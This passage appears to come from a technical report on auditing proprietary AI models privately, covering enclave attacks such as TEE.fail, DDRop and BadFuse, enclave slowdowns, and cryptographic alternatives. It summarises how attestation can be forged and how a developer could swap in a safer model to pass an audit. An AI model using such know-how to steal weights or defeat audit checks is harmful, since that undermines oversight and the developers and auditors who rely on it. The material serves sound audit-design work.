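These figures assume two bytes for each logit and four for each probability. At two bytes per weight, the last layer of LLaMA 65B takes about 520 MB and the whole model about 130 GB. The pass-or-fail results are far too small to contain a useful part of either.

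A limit on output size also protects against a malicious audit program, which could copy pieces of the weights into a number labelled as a probability. With a 40-byte limit, the program could leak at most 40 bytes per run through the official output. Repeated runs could leak more, however, and a single run could reveal a short secret such as the hidden dimension, which fits in two bytes.

The developer's code could also try to send out the auditor's prompts. Both sides therefore need to approve all the code before it runs, or at least restrict the hidden parts to functions that can't send data out.

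Strict egress control makes the audit less informative. An auditor who receives only a pass or a fail can't check whether the judge misclassified a reply and can't follow up on an unexpected result. Releasing the replies would help with both, but someone could also use them to distill the model.

### Attacks on the memory hardware

A server's memory sits in modules separate from the processor, so data has to travel between the two. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, to read or interfere with this traffic. The data is encrypted, but researchers have found that encryption alone does not protect it.

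In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who sees encrypted patterns repeat can work out some of the data.

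The researchers recovered the key that certifies attestation reports on Intel machines, even from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trusted. With that key, they could sign false reports for a machine with no protection. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and run AI programs outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's check. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

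Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of Intel's protections, as the company had already said of WireTap and Battering RAM, two interposer attacks on servers with older memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

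The researchers suggest that users either require evidence that the machine is in a secure data centre or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. The second measure is especially important for audits. If an auditor accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip, a key stolen from one machine could make a different, unprotected machine look safe, even if the audit machine itself is guarded.

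In September 2026 another team disclosed a cheaper and less conspicuous attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). It uses an interposer whose parts cost $159 and which an attacker can install in minutes. The attacker can then do the rest through software, but still needs control of the host. The interposer stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor later reads old data instead. The processor doesn't detect this because the old data decrypts correctly and nothing checks whether it is current.

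On Intel TDX, the researchers achieved two results:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, while its attestation status stayed the same. This worked only in TDX's default security mode.
- They gave a rogue virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, so it passed attestation even though it could contain any software they liked. This also worked in TDX's stronger mode.

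The first result would expose the weights and prompts in a running audit. The second would let an attacker trick both parties into sending them to a machine the attacker controls. DDRop can also interfere with AMD's confidential virtual machines. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication, but both companies had already ruled physical attacks out of scope.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make attacks on enclaves too expensive to be worthwhile. An enclave that can be attacked with a $159 device doesn't meet that aim when it holds the weights of a leading model. RAND recommends that enclaves for the most dangerous models include protection against physical attacks, but current Intel and AMD servers lack this protection.

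### Attacks through software

Enclaves are supposed to withstand a malicious host that uses only software, so their makers can't dismiss software attacks in the same way. These attacks are also more practical, because an attacker who has taken over the host doesn't have to enter the building.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which a malicious host interferes with how the chip sets up its memory protections. The chip's checks pass even though the protections are not in place. The host can then read and change the enclave's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. This attack would defeat every part of an enclave audit except the limits on output.

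*SKYFALL*, made public in November 2026, describes how privileged software on the host can recover some of a confidential virtual machine's data from what is left in an AMD processor's cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. The attack builds on an earlier flaw and exploits gaps in the fixes for it. AMD has assigned the new flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

The BadFuse attack by Shen and Qin recovers the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker with the seed can calculate the secret for any firmware version, including K₁₀ in the example above, and sign a report for firmware that the machine isn't running. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware.

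AMD acknowledged the first stage of the attack and published a security notice in May 2026. It said the second stage required no action because it depended on a flaw already disclosed in 2021. That flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so an auditor would do better to use a newer processor.

AMD has fixed several other flaws through firmware updates. Each update raises the version number, so a verifier can reject reports from older versions. BadFuse is serious because it defeats this safeguard on Milan. New flaws also appear often. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in a single round in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Developers and auditors should therefore check the latest security notices shortly before an audit.

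Some attacks have targeted AI models directly. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal (2025), which used the same kind of leak to steal a neural network's input data. In an audit, the weights would be the developer's secret and the input data would be the auditor's. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which prevents the host from reading encrypted memory through software, but TEE.fail bypassed it with physical access.

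An attacker may be able to steal data without breaking the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a study of secure connections to enclaves, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The study found that a user could check a genuine enclave and still send data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. The body that sets internet standards is now using mathematical checks as it develops a standard for these connections. In an audit, the flaw could send the prompts or the key to the weights to the wrong machine.

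### Weak points in NVIDIA's GPU enclaves

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the traffic between an AMD processor and an H100. They didn't recover any weights or prompts, and they found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of most commands and transfers. A malicious host could still learn something about the computation and possibly interfere with it:

- Information about the order and status of commands was unencrypted. By changing it, the host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.
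- Large transfers took longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size.
- The signals that confirm the GPU has erased its memory were unprotected, so the host could tamper with them. This is a concern at the end of an audit, when both parties want to know that their data is gone.
- The host could still read 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control area. NVIDIA has not explained what they contain.

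The most important question for a developer, how well the weights are protected on their way to the GPU, remains open. Weights travel there through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Key parts of CUDA are closed, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects the data. They also tested a single GPU, so their results don't cover the connections between GPUs that a large model needs. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining command information and making the timing less revealing.

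### Does it matter who hosts the machine?

The host has the best opportunity to attack an enclave, so the risk depends on what the host doesn't already have.

| Host | What the host could gain by breaking the enclave |
|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's prompts, and a way to substitute a different model |
| Auditor | The full weights |
| Independent cloud company | The weights and the prompts |

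If the developer hosts the machine, breaking the enclave doesn't put the weights at any additional risk. However, the auditor's prompts stay private and the result stays valid only if the developer doesn't use any of the attacks above, including the physical ones. The enclave still prevents accidental leaks, such as prompts that end up in a log and later in training data, so the developer would have to deliberately attack its own machine to get the prompts.

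The arrangement is most dangerous for the developer when the auditor hosts the enclave. The auditor could install an interposer in private, and a forged report could cause the key-management system to release the key to an unprotected machine. The auditor would then have a complete copy of the weights, which the developer could never take back. A thief who broke into the auditor's facility could do the same.

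Hosting by an independent cloud company protects both secrets best of the three options, because neither side has physical access to the server. The remaining physical risks come from the company's staff and contractors, tampering before the server is installed, and governments that can compel access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list all of these as routes for DDRop. A developer that already runs its models in the same company's data centres takes on little extra risk to the weights. If the developer owns the cloud company, however, the auditor should treat this as hosting by the developer.

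Even if they use an independent cloud company, both parties need to know that the attestation report comes from a machine in its data centre. Without evidence of this or a list of approved processors, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off a machine anywhere as the one the parties agreed to use. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this problem.

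## How much does an enclave slow an audit?

An enclave can slow a language model by less than 1% or by almost half, depending mainly on the software that runs the model and how many requests it handles at once. Either slowdown is acceptable for most audits. The number of replies an auditor has to sample affects how long an audit takes far more than the enclave does.

### Where the time goes

An enclave barely slows calculation inside the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The chain took 7.03 seconds outside an enclave and 7.04 seconds inside one.

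The delays come from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. A GPU normally reads data straight from the processor's memory, but it can't read an enclave's encrypted memory. The data instead passes in encrypted form through shared memory, as described earlier, which cut the transfer speed on the B300 from 55 GB to 11 GB per second.

Little data crosses this link while a model generates text, because the weights are already on the GPU. But the processor also sends the GPU a stream of commands, often hundreds for each token, and each one has to take the encrypted route. Khan, Asad and Grunseid measured the delay on a B200, another Blackwell GPU, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A command took 3.45 microseconds outside the enclave and 15.7 inside, a difference of about 12. When they ran a model with 9 billion weights on vLLM, the program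 sent about 185 commands per step, which predicts a delay of

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51.

A feature called CUDA Graphs avoids most of this slowdown. It records a sequence of commands once, and the GPU replays the whole sequence after a single instruction. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, the enclave made each step 2.41 times as long without CUDA Graphs and 1.04 times as long with them. vLLM normally records each step in many short pieces, so it still sends many commands.

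The enclave can also leave the GPU idle. After each step, the GPU copies the new token back to the processor. The processor normally prepares the next step during this copy, but in an enclave it may have to wait for the copy to finish. Khan and colleagues found that this wait reduced the speed of the standard version of SGLang, another program for running language models, by 34% to 39%. Patches that move the wait to a separate part of the program kept the loss below 1% on a different model.

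Yin and Wang trace vLLM's slowdown to a different operation, small copies from the processor to the GPU. In their test, 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, and they ruled out the overhead of sending commands as the cause. But both teams place the problem on the link between the processor and the GPU, and both found that software changes could remove much of it.

### What the studies measured

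*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that an enclave reduced speed by less than 7% for most typical queries on the H100 and H200, NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference*, by a team at ETH Zurich, reported a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured losses about twice as large, at 15% and 17% of normal speed for two models. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the speed inside the enclave.

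NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance on Blackwell. The measurements in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* show losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their Gemini audit below 5%, but they took that figure from an older NVIDIA post instead of measuring it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports some of the largest losses.

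The table gives the share of normal speed, in tokens per second, that each test lost in an enclave.

| Study | GPUs | Model | Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time, vLLM | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time, vLLM | 8.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
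| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once, patched SGLang | Under 1% |
| Khan and colleagues | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, replies of 2,048 tokens, patched SGLang | About 3% |
| Khan and colleagues | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | The same with replies of 256 tokens | 14% |
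| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | Text generation, vLLM | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Text generation, vLLM | 25% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | One short request at a time, vLLM | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | 32 long requests at once, vLLM | 30% |

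### Why the figures disagree

Differences in software explain much of the disagreement between the Blackwell figures. The low figures come from SGLang with patches for enclaves, and most of the high ones come from programs without such patches. In a test with 128 requests at once, Yin and Wang cut the loss from 21% to 9% just by turning off one vLLM feature, which tries to overlap data transfers with calculation but works poorly in an enclave.

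The slowdown also depends on how much work the GPU does per step. The delays are largely fixed, so they take a smaller share of the time when the GPU handles many requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, reports that overhead is high for small batches and short prompts and falls as they grow. A very light load can also hide the delays. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 1.1% when requests arrived at only 1.19 a second, because the link was idle most of the time. An auditor who wants millions of replies would keep the machine busy, so that figure is a poor guide to an audit.

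Faster GPUs can show a larger percentage slowdown because they shorten the calculation but not the fixed delays. The same workload slowed by about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and by about 26% on a B300. Zhu and colleagues found no measurable slowdown when they ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B on an H100, but the model generated only 2.5 tokens a second, so the delays made up very little of the total time.

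It is less clear why Wang and colleagues measured twice the loss that other teams found on the H100. They used different models and loads, and did not record which steps took the extra time.

Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Zhu, Yin and Yin's co-author Kevin Wang work at Phala, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil. Both companies sell enclave services. Khan, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a similar interest, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the pattern, since Phala and Tinfoil published some of the largest slowdowns. Many of the figures come from single runs, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

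### The GLM-5.1 test

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results of the test closest to a safety audit. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the test on Tinfoil's enclave platform, using eight H200s and GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran on vLLM with *vLLM-lens*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that lets researchers read and alter a model's activations.

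vLLM-lens attaches small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A CUDA Graph replays only the recorded GPU operations and would skip this code, so the tool turns CUDA Graphs off. The processor then has to send every command separately through the encrypted link.

| Setup | Time outside the enclave | Time inside | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
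| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not published |
| vLLM with vLLM-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma report a slowdown of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, but their table labels only the lower figure as GLM-5.1's. The times in seconds appear to come from a second model, which they do not name. Unlike the percentages in the previous table, these are increases in time, so a 33.4% increase means a 25% loss in speed.

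The second row shows that turning off CUDA Graphs causes nearly all of the extra slowdown, with or without the tool. Turning them off also made the model 3.6 times slower outside the enclave, so an auditor who uses vLLM-lens loses much more time to this than to the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off CUDA Graphs only for the layers under study, but they have not built this.

An audit that reads only the final logits shouldn't need such a tool, because vLLM can return log-probabilities in its normal output with CUDA Graphs on. The slowdown for GLM-5.1 should therefore be closer to 6.7% than to 33%, but none of these studies measured it, and two things could raise it.

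- **Size of the output.** A full list of logits is much larger than a single token. For a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, at two bytes per logit, it takes up about 0.4 MB. Copying it from a B300 at the enclave's reduced speed would take about 0.03 milliseconds per token, plus a fixed delay for each transfer. The audit program could avoid most of this by working out the probabilities on the GPU.
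- **Length of the generated text.** To score a fixed reply, the model reads the prompt and reply in one pass and generates almost nothing. The nearest measurement on several GPUs is the 14% loss for 256-token replies on eight B200s. Khan and colleagues attribute it to the large amount of data that the GPUs exchange while they read the prompt.

### Loading the model and using several GPUs

The weights have to cross the slow link when the system loads the model. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 63 GB, into a B300 in an enclave. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in parallel and preparing them in advance. They did not publish times for the same loaders outside an enclave, so it is uncertain how much of the 287 seconds is due to the enclave.

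At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 would be about 12 times as large and, at the same rates, would take between 90 seconds and an hour to load. An audit normally loads the model once, so loading time matters only if the auditor compares many versions or has to restart often. Khan and colleagues did not measure the additional time needed to start the enclave and check its attestation reports.

Large models also need several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in an enclave on Blackwell. The H200 had almost the same delay, 9 to 13 microseconds, even though it does not encrypt the connection between GPUs. Encryption therefore can't be the main cause, and Verma and Drean suspect setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

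Using fewer GPUs can reduce the speed lost to an enclave. When Khan and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s instead of eight, the loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the speed of eight. For Kimi K2.6 on standard vLLM, Verma and Drean found that the same change reduced the loss from 54% to 41% for a single request, and from 32% to 27% for 128 requests at once.

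None of these studies measured a model spread over several servers. Khan and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's enclave mode blocks direct transfers between the network card and the GPU's memory, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPU. The slowdown could be much larger for models that don't fit on one server, which are the models Trask and colleagues want to audit next.

### What this adds to an audit

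In June 2026, Phala (2026) ran GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5.1, in an enclave on eight H200s and generated 1,644 tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* lists a retail rental price of $2.05 per GPU per hour, or $16.40 for all eight. The table uses these figures to estimate the time and cost of the sampling audits described earlier, which test the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, assuming replies of 100 tokens. Phala did not run the same test outside an enclave, so the last two columns show how much of the total time would be due to the enclave if it made the audit take 7% or 33% longer.

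| Probability of a harmful reply | Replies needed | Total time | Rental cost | Enclave's share at 7% | Enclave's share at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 94,000 | 1.6 hours | $26 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 940,000 | 16 hours | $260 | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.4 million | 6.6 days | $2,600 | 10 hours | 1.6 days |
| 1 in a million | 940 million | 1.8 years | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 5 months |

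These rough estimates leave out the judge that classifies the replies, and machines with enclave features may cost more to rent. Even so, the same audits are practical with or without the enclave. Sampling for a harm of 1 in 10,000 is practical, while sampling for one in a million is slow unless the auditor rents many more GPUs. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, would save far more time than removing the enclave. An audit of exact wordings is even shorter. Scoring one 100-token reply to each of the 313 prompts covers 31,300 reply tokens, which would take about 19 seconds even at the speed at which GLM-5.2 generates text.

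A slowdown matters more in a search with a time limit. BOA, the jailbreak search described earlier, had ten minutes per prompt and often ran out of time. If an enclave halved BOA's speed, it could examine only half as many possible replies, so more searches would end without an answer. The auditor could allow 20 minutes per prompt, which would raise the maximum total for 128 prompts from about 21 hours to 43. This is still a modest amount of computing, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their audits more than computing did.

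## Can cryptography replace trusted hardware?

Cryptography can't yet replace an enclave in an audit of a large proprietary model. The methods that hide both the auditor's prompts and the developer's weights have taken minutes per token, even on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Zero-knowledge proofs are much faster, and researchers have used them on a model with 400 billion weights. But these proofs don't hide the prompts from the developer.

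| Tool | Who does the computing | Hides the weights from the auditor? | Hides the prompts from the developer? | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Developer and auditor together, or servers acting for them | Yes | Yes | Little in basic versions, which assume that everyone follows the rules |
| Homomorphic encryption | The developer, on encrypted prompts | Yes | Yes | Nothing about which model ran |
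| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer, who also makes the proof | Yes | No | That a particular set of weights produced the output |

### Computing with shared secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the technique's goal as ensuring that no party learns more about the others' inputs than the output reveals. In an audit, the developer would supply the weights and the auditor would supply the prompts.

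Many systems do this by secret sharing. Each side splits each of its secret numbers into random pieces, called shares, and gives one to the other side. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 99 + 2 makes 1. The developer's secret is 42 and the auditor's is 15. The developer picks 87 at random, keeps it and sends the auditor 55, because 87 + 55 makes 142, which wraps around to 42. The auditor splits 15 in the same way.

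| | Developer's computer | Auditor's computer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 87 | 55 | 42 |
| Shares of 15 | 68 | 47 | 15 |
| Sum of the shares | 55 | 2 | 57 |

The auditor learns nothing from the 55, since it fits every possible secret from 0 to 99 equally well. Each computer adds the two shares it holds, and when they combine their results they get 57, the correct sum. However, the auditor can subtract 15 from that sum to find the developer's secret, even though the computation itself revealed nothing.

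Addition needs no messages between the computers until the end. Multiplication is harder. If the secrets are a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, their product is

a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

and the two middle terms combine numbers that sit on different computers. The parties have to exchange masked values to calculate them, although they can handle a whole matrix in one exchange.

### Why a transformer's non-linear steps are expensive

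A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates matrix multiplications with non-linear steps. These include softmax and activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Even ReLU is hard to compute on shares, because it depends on the secret number's sign. In the example, the numbers from 50 to 99 could stand for negative values, so that 95 means −5. A computer that holds the share 87 can't determine whether the secret is 42 or 95, and neither can the computer with the other share. To find the sign without revealing the number, they have to work through its digits together, exchanging messages as they go. A language model needs an enormous number of such steps for each token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead of multi-party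 computation.

Designers can avoid some of the work by replacing a function with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. For example, softmax requires the exponential function, and 1 + x + x²/2 is a simple approximation to it. At x = 0.1 the two agree to within 0.02%, but at x = −3 the polynomial gives 2.5, while the true value is 0.05. Real systems use better approximations, but these also work only over a limited range and leave small errors.

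Such errors matter more in a threshold audit than in ordinary use. If an approximation lowered each token's natural log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token reply would seem 2.7 times less likely than it is. The model could still answer ordinary questions as well as before, so a good score on a standard test doesn't show that its small probabilities are accurate.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts a prompt and sends it to the developer. The developer runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can decrypt. This avoids the constant exchange of messages, but each operation on encrypted numbers takes far more computing. The schemes commonly used for this work support only addition and multiplication, so the non-linear steps again need substitutes. Each multiplication also adds noise to the encrypted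 number, which the developer must periodically reduce with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Because the developer can't read the prompts, it can't train the model on them or recognise a particular test question. But it knows that an encrypted prompt comes from an auditor, since ordinary customers send plain text. It could run a safer model on every encrypted prompt, and the auditor couldn't tell. Basic multi-party computation has the same weakness, because the developer can feed in the weights of a different model.

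### How fast is private inference?

*FuseFSS* (2026) reports one of the fastest recent results for two-party computation. The researchers tested BERT-large, an older model with about 340 million weights that analyses text but doesn't generate it. With one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU for each party, an input of 128 tokens took 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for Sigma, the best earlier system of its kind. The two parties exchanged 2.4 GB of data. They also needed 37 GB of key material, which took another 2.5 seconds to generate and could be used for only one input. Processing the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with one input for each, would require 11.6 TB of keys. The security guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol, which an auditor may not want to take on trust.

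*ENSI* (2025) describes tests of homomorphic encryption on a version of LLaMA-3 with 700 million weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens, the largest scale of secure inference known to the researchers. They ran the model on a 32-core processor with an A100 GPU. They used settings from BitNet b1.58, a design in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so the method doesn't apply directly to a model trained in the usual way. Accuracy on three sets of common-sense and sentiment questions was nearly the same as without encryption, but those tests don't measure the probabilities of unlikely replies.

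Older systems ran larger models, but very slowly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects their results. With LLaMA-7B, one multi-party system took about five minutes per token and another, BumbleBee, took about eight. THOR, which uses homomorphic encryption, took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model even smaller than BERT-large. Iron exchanged about 285 GB of data, and BOLT about 60 GB.

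At five minutes per token, scoring one 100-token reply to each StrongREJECT prompt would take 109 days. Sampling replies to the same prompts to look for a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take almost 900 years. Eight H200s can do the same sampling in about 16 hours with GLM-5.2, a model roughly 100 times larger. In an enclave that halved their speed, this would take about 32 hours.

*Maverick* (2026) presents a faster approach in which the server does the matrix multiplications and the user's computer does the rest. When the protocol hides the user's input, it generates tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, a rival system, in a data-centre setting with random masks prepared in advance. If the user only wants to verify the server's work, a laptop can generate 7 to 15 tokens a second with Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights. But the design protects the user's input, not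 the model's weights, and *Maverick* demonstrates it on models whose weights are already public.

### How a developer proves an output

A zero-knowledge proof of a model's output works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short code that reveals nothing about them but prevents the developer from switching to other weights later.
2. The developer runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate values.
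3. A program expresses the whole run as equations, which hold only if every multiplication, rounding and table lookup is correct.
4. The developer makes a proof by answering random challenges about these equations. Someone who had cheated would have a negligible chance of answering them all correctly.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output, without seeing the weights.

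Two papers from early 2024 propose ways to use this in audits. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes how developers can prove a private model's test results, and how users can later check that a reply came from the same weights. The researchers tested the method on several kinds of model, up to small transformers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general protocol called ZKAudit. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request the result of any agreed function of the data or the model, which the developer returns with a proof. ZKAudit keeps the weights secret but not the architecture, and the researchers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

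### The model in the proof is slightly different

Proofs work with whole numbers, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round as they calculate. The rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles at once, so the same prompt can give slightly different logits on different runs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines a whole-number version of each model that always gives exactly the same result, and replaces the non-linear steps with table lookups.

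The whole numbers in the equations also wrap around, as in the secret-sharing example, but at about 2.1 billion. A dishonest developer could exploit this by changing a calculation so that it comes out right only after wrapping. Sable prevents this by proving limits on the intermediate values that keep them from wrapping.

Converting a model to whole numbers changes its probabilities. On ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) it gave each token in the text, was 8.3% higher, so a typical 100-token passage from that text would be about 2,900 (1.083¹⁰⁰) times less likely than under the original. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, but a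 threshold audit depends on the probabilities themselves.

For this reason, a proof about the whole-number version is weak evidence of how often the original model gives a harmful reply. Solberg argues that the provider should serve the whole-number version to the public. The audit would then apply exactly to the model people use, but they would have to accept lower accuracy.

### Current proof times

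The largest model in the published results is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A team at Anthropic and several outside institutions introduced FlashProve, the system that proves the model's outputs, in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Sable, published the same month, handles smaller models but longer texts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate system that checks only random samples of the computation. The table also includes an older system, zkLLM (2024), with timings from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The three newer systems each ran on a single GPU.

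| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to make it | Size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 s | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random samples from one response | 450 s | 8.4 MB | By design, but a full proof of this is still missing for this version |

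Progress has been fast. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. But results vary widely between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that the DeepProve system (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, *DeepProve*, 2026) took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of 3 to 4 kB for each part of a layer. However, its complete tests stop at a hidden dimension of 128, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, while LLaMA 65B has one of 8,192.

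Making a proof still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. The developer spends another 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests. For Sable, Solberg puts the ratio between 41 and 50 and the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

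FlashProve could be practical for a small audit. If the audit needed one proof for each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, one GPU could make them in about 49 minutes, and the auditor could check them in about an hour and a half, at 17 seconds each on 24 processor threads. A sampling audit for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 needs 940,000 replies. Proving one 1,024-token request for each would take 101 days on one GPU and produce 17.7 TB of proofs.

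Researchers differ on how soon proofs will be fast enough for routine use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating a sample of the computations on isolated machines for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

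### What these proofs leave out

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one output token and establishes that it was the model's most likely choice after the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a shortened reply as complete. More importantly for an audit, a proof of the most likely token doesn't give the probability of a less likely one.

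Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals some information about the run. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, but a sampling audit for a harm with a rate of only 1 in 100 takes 94,000 replies. Sable is therefore suitable for auditing open models, whose weights are already public.

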